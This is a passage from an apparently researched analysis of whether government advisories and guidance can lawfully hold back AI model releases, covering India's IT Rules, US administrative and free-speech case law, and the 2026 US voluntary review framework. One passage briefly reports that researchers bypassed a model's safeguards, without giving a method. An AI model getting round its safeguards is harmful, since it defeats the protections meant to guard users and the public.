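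The last finding matters most for Rule 3(4), because both amendments rely on the same rule-making power in section 87. According to Sarkar and colleagues, the court also objected that the government had not laid the fact-check amendment before Parliament. In an earlier statement, SFLC.in noted that that amendment was narrower than Rule 3(4), since it covered only one type of content. Business Today's *Posting news online* reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation expects a rule on obeying advisories to face "identical challenges".

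The parallel is close but incomplete. Much of the judgment rested on freedom of speech, which an advisory about testing AI models might restrict less directly. The ruling is also not final, because the government appealed to the Supreme Court, where the case was still pending when SFLC.in commented on the draft in spring 2026.

#### The Sahyog takedown portal

The ministry's best recent precedent comes from the Karnataka High Court and concerns Sahyog, an online portal through which officials send takedown notices to platforms. A cybercrime centre under the Home Ministry set it up. Officials rely on section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act, under which an intermediary loses its safe harbour if it fails to remove unlawful content after the government notifies it. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the Internet Freedom Foundation calls this route "procedurally simpler, faster" than formal blocking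 and objects that it lacks hearings and independent review.

X Corp, the owner of the social network X, asked the court to stop officials from using section 79 in this way. It argued, much as critics of the 2024 advisory had, that section 79 gives officials no power to issue orders. It said the government could block content only under section 69A, which has its own safeguards and a shorter list of permitted grounds. It relied on *Shreya Singhal v Union of India* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that an intermediary must remove content only after receiving a court order or a government notification.

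Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the petition in September 2025. He held that *Shreya Singhal* concerned an older set of rules and could not simply be applied to the 2021 rules. He praised Sahyog as serving the public good and accepted the government's argument that social media needed regulation. He also held that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on Article 19, which protects only citizens.

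X has appealed. If the judgment stands, it will be harder to argue that section 79 can never support a government demand. It would still not support a MeitY requirement that AI models be approved. Officials who use Sahyog can cite section 79's wording on government notices of unlawful content, but that wording does not cover model approval.

The government has since changed the takedown system by formal amendment. In October 2025 it required senior officials to authorise notices and give reasons for them, and introduced periodic review, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025). In February 2026 it gave platforms three hours to remove unlawful content, down from 36, as Human Rights Watch reports. MeitY can therefore amend the IT Rules when it wants a binding result, which makes it harder to argue that only advisories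 are fast enough for AI.

### Advisories without the rule

MeitY has kept issuing advisories while the draft is pending. During protests in Delhi in October 2026, it asked social media platforms to act immediately on recycled footage, impersonation and synthetic content, while respecting lawful expression (Business Today's *Govt issues advisory to social media platforms amid CJP protest in capital* (2026)). It also asked for labels and public awareness campaigns, and reminded platforms that their actions had to comply with the IT Act and Rules (Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026)). In November, the central government sent streaming services and news sites an advisory on nine subjects, including AI-generated content (Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026)).

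In an advisory reported on 2 December, MeitY asked platforms to share government takedown notices with the affected users so they would know what the platform had done and which law they had allegedly broken. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) adds that the advisory does not cover blocking orders under section 69A. Critics of Sahyog had long complained of secrecy, so the advisory is an improvement. But because it is only an advisory, users may have no way to enforce it if a platform withholds the notice.

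None of these advisories calls for companies to get approval before releasing an AI model. This is consistent with the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which MeitY published in November 2025. The *Guidelines* conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now. They favour applying existing laws on matters such as data protection, consumer rights and crime, amending those laws where there are gaps, and relying on voluntary commitments for much of the rest. One gap they identify is the IT Act's definition of an intermediary.

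The guidelines therefore leave frontier models under laws that give no one the power to approve them. They also propose a governance group and give the national AI Safety Institute a role in testing and research, but neither body would have statutory authority to hold back a release. A committee can reasonably judge that India does not yet need such a power. If the government later decides that it does, the guidelines suggest amending the law, which is sounder than relying on Rule 3(4).

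The government may already be moving that way. In November 2026 it was considering changes to safe harbour that could make platforms liable for content their algorithms promote, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). The talks also covered giving the government advance notice of products, according to SFLC.in's summary of an Indian Express report. Such a duty would require notification rather than approval, and if Parliament wrote it into the IT Act, MeitY would not need an advisory to impose it.

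## When US courts treat guidance as a binding rule

India's draft rule would openly make advisories binding. American courts more often hear cases in which an agency says its guidance is not binding and a company says it has no real choice but to obey. Judges decide these disputes mainly under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make rules and when people can challenge them in court. The Act would apply to most memos in which a federal agency tried to hold back AI models.

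### Rules, interpretations and policy statements

Federal agencies must normally go through notice and comment before they make a binding rule. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives) exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy". Congress defined neither term and left the courts to decide what each covers.

The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, hears many of the lawsuits against agencies. The D.C. Circuit's *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014) offers working definitions:

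- A legislative rule imposes a legal duty that the agency could enforce against someone who breaks it, or sets a binding condition for getting a permit or licence. It generally needs notice and comment.
- An interpretive rule explains what an existing statute or regulation already requires, without adding to it.
- A policy statement explains how the agency plans to use discretion it already has, for example over which violations to pursue or which permits to grant.

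Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, admitted in the opinion that these descriptions are "often of little help in particular cases". The Congressional Research Service's *General Policy Statements* explains that lawsuits over policy statements often depend on whether the document is really a legislative rule. If a court finds that it is, and the agency skipped notice and comment, the court will usually set the document aside. The agency can then start again with the proper procedure, provided a statute gives it power over the subject.

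### Discretion on paper and in practice

In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used a numerical safety threshold that resembles a capability threshold for AI. It set an "action level" of 20 parts per billion for aflatoxins, poisons that mould produces in corn, and producers whose corn exceeded it could face enforcement. The FDA had not sought public comment on the level, and a group of organisations and private citizens sued. The agency replied that the level was only a statement of its enforcement policy.

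The challengers won in the D.C. Circuit's *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987). The judges considered whether the FDA's action level for a contaminant in corn imposed obligations immediately and whether it left officials genuinely free to decide otherwise. They gave some weight to the FDA's own description of the level, but far more to the language the agency had used before the lawsuit. In earlier cases, the choice between "will" and "may" had been decisive. Under FDA regulations, an action level could "define" when food was adulterated and "prohibit" a contaminant. Producers also needed exemptions to sell corn above the level, which would make little sense if the level bound nobody.

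The FDA's one good argument was that if it took a producer to court, it would still have to prove that the corn was adulterated, and a reading above 20 parts per billion would not be enough. The majority accepted this but found that the FDA had bound itself, because its lawyer conceded that it could hardly prosecute anyone whose corn was below the level. Judge Kenneth Starr dissented. He would have considered only whether the action level had the force of law in a later case, and it did not. Starr's test is easier to apply, but it would let an agency set a threshold without ever hearing objections to the number, even if everyone followed it.

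An agency can also lose because of how its staff are likely to behave. In November 2014 the Secretary of Homeland Security issued a memo that would have let many parents of US citizens and permanent residents apply to stay and work in the country. The memo told officials to decide case by case. Texas and 25 other states sued. Blackman (2015), in *Texas v. U.S. Part III*, stresses the trial judge's factual finding that the programme left officials no real discretion. The judge relied partly on a similar earlier programme, where officials had denied only about 5 percent of applications. The appeals court accepted the finding and kept the programme on hold. The Supreme Court split 4–4 in 2016, which left that result in place.

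The Fifth Circuit (2015), the appeals court that covers Texas, also rejected the government's claim that it was merely declining to enforce the law. Courts rarely review decisions not to prosecute, but this memo would have given people "lawful presence", which made them eligible for benefits such as driver's licences. The distinction could matter for AI. A developer or rival would struggle to sue an office that chose not to pursue certain releases, but would have a better case against an office that issued clearance certificates making companies eligible for public contracts.

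Judge Carolyn King, who dissented from the Fifth Circuit (2015) ruling, objected that the trial judge had called the memo's promise of discretion a pretext before the programme began and without an evidentiary hearing. In her view, a memo that officials applied case by case needed no notice and comment. Her objection would carry weight in a challenge to a new AI memo, because the court would not yet have a record of how officials used it.

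### Practical pressure and legal effect

Companies often worry more about the consequences of ignoring an agency's guidance than about its wording. The D.C. Circuit has ruled both ways on whether that pressure makes guidance binding.

Under the Clean Air Act, factories and power plants need operating permits from their states, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can block a permit by objecting within 45 days. In a 19-page guidance document released in 1998, EPA told states to check whether existing pollution-monitoring requirements were good enough and to put stricter ones in permits where they were not. EPA stated in the last paragraph that the document was only guidance.

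Judge Raymond Randolph (2000), in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, dismissed the disclaimer in EPA's guidance as boilerplate that the agency had been using since 1991. He wrote that guidance is binding in practice if an agency treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies to believe that their permits will be invalid unless they comply. State officials were already citing EPA's guidance to demand continuous smoke monitors. The court set the guidance aside because EPA had in effect amended its own regulation without notice and comment.

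Fourteen years later, in *National Mining*, the same court declined to review EPA's "Final Guidance" on coal mines. EPA had recommended a limit on the electrical conductivity of nearby streams, which rises with their salt content. Mining companies argued that EPA would block any permit that didn't meet the limit. Kavanaugh accepted that companies might feel pressure "because the writing is on the wall", but found that EPA had not ordered them to do anything. He treated the document's actual legal effect as the most important factor, and also considered how EPA had described and applied it. EPA's lawyer had conceded in court that states were "free to ignore it". If EPA later blocked a permit, the applicant could sue then, and EPA would have to justify its decision without relying on the guidance.

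The two rulings are partly consistent, since EPA gave the states orders in 1998 and only recommendations in the later document. But a company waiting for a permit might have felt much the same pressure from both, and a careful lawyer can rewrite most orders as recommendations. Under the 2014 approach, a frontier developer that delayed a launch to please an agency would have trouble challenging the guidance in court unless it could show a command, a threat or a pattern of enforcement.

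### Reinterpreting an existing duty

Agencies sometimes say that they are only explaining a duty companies already have, as MeitY did in India. US agencies have considerable freedom to do this under the Supreme Court's decision in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015). The Labor Department had told employers in 1999 and 2001 that mortgage-loan officers were entitled to overtime pay. It reversed itself in 2006 and again in 2010, each time without seeking comment. The D.C. Circuit had required notice and comment when an agency significantly changed a settled interpretation of its own regulation. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, holding that an agency can change an interpretation without notice and comment because it can issue one that way.

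In exchange for this convenience, the agency gets an interpretation that lacks the force of law. Any change must also be reasoned well enough to survive judicial review. Several justices still worried that agencies could write vague regulations and then fill them in through interpretations to which courts would defer. *Administrative Law Leading Case*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment, traces this concern about self-dealing through three opinions. The Court narrowed that kind of deference in 2019.

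An AI agency could use this freedom only to explain a duty that a statute or regulation already imposed. If a regulation required developers to test their models, the agency could probably say which tests it considered adequate. It could not use guidance to make developers wait for permission, for the same reason that EPA could not use guidance to expand its monitoring rule.

### Reaching a court

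A company can usually raise these arguments only against "final" agency action, meaning a finished decision with legal effect. The test for finality comes from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a case about a formally advisory document. The Fish and Wildlife Service had advised the federal agency running an irrigation project to keep more water in its reservoirs to protect two endangered fish species. Ranchers who stood to lose water sued. The Supreme Court found the advice final because the irrigation agency would be protected from penalties for harming the fish only if it met the Service's conditions.

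Courts may therefore be able to review an advisory if another law attaches a consequence to ignoring it. India's draft Rule 3(4) would attach the loss of safe harbour. A company does not always have to break the rules before it can go to court. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Supreme Court let a peat-mining company challenge a finding that its land contained protected waters without first digging and risking heavy fines.

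An AI developer would be in a weaker position than the ranchers or the peat company if no statute penalised an uncleared release. The memo alone would have no legal consequence, so a judge might never consider whether the agency had the power to write it. An agency with no power can therefore be harder to sue than one that exceeds the power it has.

Presidential action is even harder to challenge under the Act. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts challenged a census method that had led it to lose a seat in the House of Representatives. The Supreme Court held that the president is not an "agency" under the Act, because courts would need an express statement from Congress to apply it to the head of another branch, and the Act contains none. A president can therefore issue an order on AI without notice and comment. A developer could not sue under the Act over the order itself,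 although it could still bring a constitutional claim.

Agencies that carry out such an order do not share this protection. In 1996 the D.C. Circuit struck down Labor Department regulations that implemented President Clinton's order against federal contractors who permanently replaced striking workers. A developer could likewise challenge a final and binding rule that an agency adopted under Executive Order 14409. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. An agency's recommendation that the president act against a model might not count as final, since the Supreme Court held in *Franklin* that the Commerce Secretary's census report was not final because the president could still change the result.

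### The FCC's attempt to enforce its internet principles

In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted an Internet Policy Statement with four principles, including that consumers are entitled to run the applications of their choice. Two years later, Comcast subscribers discovered that the company was interfering with their use of file-sharing programs. Comcast said it had to manage scarce capacity. Two advocacy groups, Free Press and Public Knowledge, complained that Comcast had violated the Policy Statement.

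The FCC agreed by 3 votes to 2, according to Arnold & Porter (2010). Comcast had already promised to adopt a new system, so the FCC ordered it to disclose the details and report its progress. If Comcast failed to do so or broke its promise, an injunction would follow automatically. Comcast complied, then took the FCC to court. It argued that the FCC had no power over Comcast's network management, that the agency had evaded the rule-making procedure, and that parts of the order were badly reasoned.

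In *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge David Tatel (2010) ruled for the company on the first argument alone. The FCC admitted that no statute expressly gave it authority over Comcast's network management. It relied instead on a clause in the Communications Act of 1934 that lets it take actions "necessary in the execution of its functions". Courts call this "ancillary" authority, and the FCC can use it only to support a responsibility that Congress has given it.

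The FCC relied mainly on two passages in which Congress had declared broad goals, such as a "rapid, efficient" communications service at reasonable charges. Tatel answered that declaring a goal does not give an agency power to pursue it. The FCC's lawyer had told the court that the same reasoning could one day support regulating the price of internet access. Tatel wrote that accepting the FCC's reasoning would "virtually free the Commission from its congressional tether".

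The FCC also cited provisions that might have granted it some power, but none supported the order. The FCC had ruled in 1998 that one of them gave it no independent authority, and another stated that it did not expand the agency's powers. Several other arguments failed because the FCC had not made them in its original order. One provision required the FCC to report to Congress on barriers facing small businesses. Tatel thought this duty might justify making companies disclose information for the report, but not telling them how to run their networks. A statute that required an agency to study AI risks might similarly support a reporting requirement without giving the agency a basis for holding back a model.

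Tatel never decided whether the FCC could have enforced its principles without first turning them into a rule. His ruling is more damaging to an AI clearance scheme than a procedural ruling would have been, because an agency cannot use notice and comment to make up for a missing statute.

The FCC could still look for a better legal basis. Next TV's *D.C. Appeals Court Vacates FCC's BitTorrent Decision* reported that the agency might reclassify internet access under the rules for telephone service. The FCC did so in 2015, reversed itself in 2017 and tried again in 2024. In January 2025 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, rejected the 2024 attempt, relying on a recent Supreme Court ruling about how to read the statutes that empower agencies.

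### Vague statutes and major questions

That ruling was *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishers had objected to a federal rule that made them pay for government-required observers on their boats, a charge the fisheries statute did not clearly authorise. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to find the best reading themselves. Judges can still find an agency's expertise persuasive, and Congress can still leave a matter to an agency's judgement. But an agency that based its power over AI models on a vague phrase could no longer win just because its reading was reasonable.

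Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs "clear congressional authorization" to claim a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied this test in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) and rejected an EPA plan to shift electricity generation away from coal, partly because Congress had repeatedly declined to adopt similar programmes. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that because of this doctrine and other rules of administrative law, an agency will need new legislation before it can run an approval system for AI. A court might well agree, particularly since senators were still negotiating a bill to create such a power in September 2026.

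The government could reply that a rule covering a few models from a few companies is not a major question, or that the doctrine should not apply to national security. The first reply is plausible for a narrow rule, but less so for one that can delay a large industry's leading products. As for the second, the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that an emergency-powers statute allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not authorise tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation, so an agency could lose even if the court agreed that the doctrine did not apply.

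### A memo that tells developers to wait

Suppose a federal office writes to every large developer, "Developers should not release a model that can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help until this office has given written clearance," even though no statute mentions clearance.

The memo would probably survive an early lawsuit in Washington, but only because it has so little legal effect. "Should" suggests advice, but "written clearance" suggests a licence, and a binding licence condition is a legislative rule. A judge would look for something that turned the sentence into a command, but would find no penalty and, in the first few weeks, no record of how officials had used the memo. The judge would probably dismiss the case because the memo was not final agency action, and the developer could lawfully release its model without clearance. A developer based in Texas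 might have a better chance in the Fifth Circuit, whose judges were willing to predict how officials would behave.

Changes in the wording, the law or the office's conduct could alter the result.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The office adds that developers may release without clearance, and acts accordingly | A policy statement; a court would dismiss an early challenge |
| The office writes "must not" and threatens to penalise violations | A legislative rule, invalid because the office skipped notice and comment and had no statutory power |
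| The wording stays the same, but officials treat every uncleared release as a violation and make developers apply for exemptions | Probably a legislative rule in practice, as with the FDA's action level |
| Officials promise not to act against any model below the threshold | The office may have bound itself, which counts in favour of treating the memo as a rule |
| An existing regulation requires testing, and the memo explains which tests are adequate | Probably an interpretive rule, which needs no notice and comment |
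| Congress requires clearance and lets the office set the threshold by rule | The office has the power, but a binding threshold would normally need notice and comment |
| The office holds notice and comment, but there is still no statute | The procedure is correct and the rule is still invalid |

How officials apply guidance is harder to prove than what the guidance says. A developer would want emails in which officials called an uncleared release a violation, or figures showing that they never waived the threshold. If the office handled these matters mostly by phone, there might be few such records.

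The agency's best defence is that the memo is genuine advice. Developers benefit from knowing which capabilities worry officials, and a written threshold helps officials treat similar models alike. The judges who struck down the FDA's action level acknowledged that guidelines can inform both companies and staff. The agency could add that the exemption for policy statements would be nearly worthless if any statement that companies took seriously lost the exemption.

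This defence is strong, but to win with it the agency's lawyer might have to concede in open court, as EPA's did, that anyone is free to ignore the document. Other developers would learn of the concession, and some might stop waiting for clearance.

### Exceptions for security and urgency

Mark and Scher warn that the usual rulemaking procedure may be too slow for AI. An agency that wanted a binding rule sooner could try the other exceptions in section 553. Even without an exception, it could save a little time by serving notice on each developer by name instead of publishing the notice, which would be practical if the rule covered only a few companies.

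Section 553 does not apply where a rule involves a "military or foreign affairs function". A model that can attack computer networks has obvious military uses. A connection with foreign affairs, however, is not always enough to qualify for the exception. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, refused to apply it to a rule denying asylum to people who crossed the Mexican border unlawfully. The government had not explained why its negotiations with Mexico required skipping public comment. A rule on selling a chatbot to American businesses would be even harder to fit within the exception.

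An agency may also skip notice and comment for "good cause" if it finds that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest and explains why. Courts interpret this exception narrowly but have accepted it for urgent safety measures. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit accepted it for a post-September 11 rule on revoking the certificates of pilots whom the government considered security threats. In 2022 the Supreme Court accepted it for a Covid vaccination requirement for health-care workers, which the government wanted in place before winter. An AI agency would have a good argument if tests had just revealed that a model due for release within days could disable a power grid, but a poor one if officials had known about the capability for a year.

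Neither exception gives an agency authority to regulate a subject. The pilot and vaccination rules both rested on statutes, and an office without one would gain no authority by skipping the comment period. For export controls, however, Congress has both granted the authority and exempted its use from most of the Administrative Procedure Act.

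## The US review framework of 2026 and the meaning of voluntary

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Taking part is voluntary, and the order contains no penalty for refusing. By the end of the month, OpenAI had limited the release of a new model because officials asked it to, and critics on both the left and the right were calling the arrangement a licensing system. Their criticism raises the question of when an official request becomes a command.

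### The text of the order

Trump came close to signing a stricter version of the June order. In May the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on a draft, according to The Information. Under the draft, developers would have shared new models with the government up to 90 days before release. People familiar with the plan thought Trump might sign it that Thursday, but he decided not to. The June order cut the period to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be had delayed the order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

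In section 3(a) of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The process measures only hacking and related skills, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model.

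Section 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework through which a developer could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

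Under the order, the 30-day period comes before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though press reports often describe it as a period before public release. The public launch could therefore come later, and the order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last. It also gives officials no instructions for a model that does badly in testing, so on paper the system provides for notification and testing but not approval.

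Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 is to be read as authorising a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A White House official later cited the order as barring any such requirement, but the wording means only that section 3 creates no licensing power. Section 5(a) expressly preserves any power that an agency already has under a statute. A developer also could not sue to enforce section 3(c), because section 5(c) denies everyone enforceable rights under the order.

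The disclaimer probably had little legal effect because, as the legal and policy site Just Security points out, the order invokes no statute that could support a permit system.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

The government made its first request before the framework existed. In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science office asked OpenAI to initially release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

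OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol on 26 June. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company limited the preview at the government's request and told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI objected to this process becoming the "long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer networks. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" on social media and wrote that the company had been planning an open one, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

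The government also had a say in who could use the preview. OpenAI supplied names and officials gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The company nonetheless described the arrangement as voluntary.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI scheduled the launch for the next day, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected the "green light" description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted," and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

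A week later, CNBC went further and reported on 17 July that the administration was taking over decisions about who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then the companies had chosen early users themselves, through the programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, presented the change as already in force. Quartz (2026) described it as a plan under which a new government programme, Gold Eagle, would have to approve partners. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* reported only that Gold Eagle "could" play this role, and included another White House denial.

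These accounts all rely on the same CNBC report and its unnamed sources, so they are weaker evidence than OpenAI's own statement about GPT-5.6. The order called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the finding and fixing of software vulnerabilities, with a deadline of 2 July according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If Gold Eagle is that clearinghouse, choosing a developer's partners would go beyond the role in the order Trump signed, although section 3(b) lets developers choose partners jointly with the government.

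### The August framework

On 3 August the White House announced it had finished the framework by the deadline, but would not describe its contents or say when it would take effect, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff went through it with invited companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not intend to publish the framework and that the order did not require it to. Companies had seen a draft and sent back edits, but at the August meeting officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, so they have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting.

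What the public knows about the contents comes mainly from people who attended or heard about those meetings. Their account is in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the framework itself:

| Subject | Reported content |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Key terms | No clear definition of "state of the art" or "national security risk" |
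| Open models | Excluded, with a statement that nothing in the framework restricts them after release |
| Security during the 30 days | High-security storage, limits on which employees can use the model and detailed logs of who does |
| Reviewers | Various administration officials, with no single office in charge |
| Timing | Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to their public form |

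The definition gives developers little guidance. One person familiar with the process told Axios that it amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". That may be enough for a few large companies in regular contact with officials, but a smaller developer would have to guess. Semafor reported industry concern that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework. Nolan (2026) reported another concern, that officials could be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

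The White House has left open models out of the review, even though early testing matters most for them because nobody can recall them after release. The review covers only models that a developer can still switch off later.

OpenAI went through the process again with GPT-6 Astra. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman said that the administration had reviewed the model, that the review was voluntary, and that "we of course did it". Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. It can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company released it broadly on 3 September. GPT-5.6 had started with a restricted preview even though it had not reached that level, so officials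 and OpenAI may have settled into a routine by September. The safety overview describes the company's own precautions but not the government's review, so outsiders cannot tell from it what officials tested or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

Astra seems to be the latest model whose developer has publicly confirmed a review. Little is publicly known about how officials handled the leading models that followed in the autumn. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including whether companies may share their models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have released it by early December.

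### The argument that this is licensing

Critics from different political camps have called the arrangement de facto licensing. One is the Center for American Progress. Another is Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who told Semafor that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the previous administration's approach. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argued that the order had created an involuntary approval system from the start. Their case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

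1. Developers of the most capable models now show them to officials before release.
2. Officials influence when those models come out and who gets them first.
3. A developer that refused would have good reason to fear government action against it.
4. Developers therefore need official consent in practice, even though no law requires it.

OpenAI has confirmed that it showed officials both GPT-5.6 and Astra, which is good evidence about one company but not yet about every frontier developer. The framework does not apply to developers that publish their weights.

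The government also clearly influenced timing and access for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI dropped a planned open launch and cited the government's request as the reason. Critics can also point to Lutnick, who wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His remark fits the White House's denial better than it first appears. The Commerce Department was lifting export controls it had imposed on Fable 5, so it had something to approve, whereas no such controls applied to GPT-5.6.

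Fear of retaliation is the hardest premise to prove. Ten days after Trump signed the order, a Commerce Department letter led Anthropic to take two models offline. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year and effectively blacklisted it. The Center for American Progress regards the export controls as an implicit threat to every other developer. A competent lawyer at OpenAI would have considered them before advising the company to refuse.

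However, a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic episode. According to Enterprise AI World, the Commerce Department acted after learning that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, not because Anthropic had refused a review. There is also no public record of an official threatening OpenAI.

#### The case for calling it cooperation

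The White House is right about the law, since OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 on 26 June without breaking any rule in the order. Defenders of the White House's position can add that OpenAI had its own good reasons to go slowly. The company justified a phased release partly on the grounds that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model. Government testers may also know about threats that a company cannot see, and a developer that has worked with those testers is in a better position if criminals later misuse its model. Altman called the Astra review a "productive process" and expects such work with safety institutes to become more important as models improve.

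This explains why a company might take part willingly, but it does not show that OpenAI was free to refuse, since giving in to a threat can also be rational. The answer depends on what OpenAI mainly feared would happen if it refused. It was cooperating if it feared that hackers would misuse GPT-5.6, but it was under pressure if it feared what the Commerce Department would do next, even if officials phrased the request politely.

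OpenAI's public statements suggest some of both. The company preferred an open launch but accepted a delay, which it described as "the strongest path to broader availability", much as a licence applicant might. The critics' description therefore fits GPT-5.6 well. It fits Astra less clearly, because there is no sign that officials delayed that model or that OpenAI wanted to release it sooner. For the industry as a whole, the evidence is too thin to support the Center for American Progress's claim that Trump has "assumed control" over frontier releases.

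### What counts as coercion in court

American courts have developed their own way of separating persuasion from coercion in free speech cases. The main case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from harmful reading. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, but it sent a book distributor notices that listed titles it found objectionable, thanked him in advance for his cooperation, and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done. The distributor stopped selling the books, and four publishers sued.

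The state argued that the commission only gave advice, which the distributor was free to ignore. The Supreme Court looked at what had happened in practice and found a system of informal censorship, even though the commission had no formal power. Justice William Brennan wrote that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, and that the distributor's compliance was not voluntary. He left room for officials to consult a distributor privately if they genuinely wanted to help him obey the law.

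The Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, was investigating insurance policies sold with the NRA's endorsement. According to the NRA, she told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also published guidance urging companies to consider the reputational risks of dealing with the NRA. The justices unanimously let the NRA's lawsuit proceed. They held that a plaintiff must point to conduct that "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" in order to punish or suppress speech, so officials may still criticise and persuade.

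The Court discussed four factors that lower courts had used to decide whether there was a threat. No single factor is decisive, and they give a mixed result for GPT-5.6.

| Factor | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Officials made a request, and no threatening language is public |
| Power over the company | The two White House offices do not license models, but Lutnick's department administers export controls |
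| How the company understood the request | OpenAI called its participation voluntary, but changed its plans and called the result bad news |
| Mention of consequences | None is known, although the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic two weeks earlier |

The government would stress that officials never mentioned a penalty. OpenAI could answer that the example from two weeks earlier made an explicit threat unnecessary. *Vullo* helps the company because the Court said officials' conduct must be read in context. But the NRA had described a specific offer made in a particular meeting, and OpenAI would need comparable detail from its calls with Lutnick or the White House.

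*Murthy v. Missouri*, also from 2024, shows that such a case can fail before a court considers coercion. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The justices held, six to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had started doing so before many of the contacts with officials. The plaintiffs could not show that a particular official's pressure had led a particular platform to restrict them, or that this was likely to happen again. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the record of pressure on Facebook was strong enough to give at least one of the users standing.

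#### What a developer would have to prove

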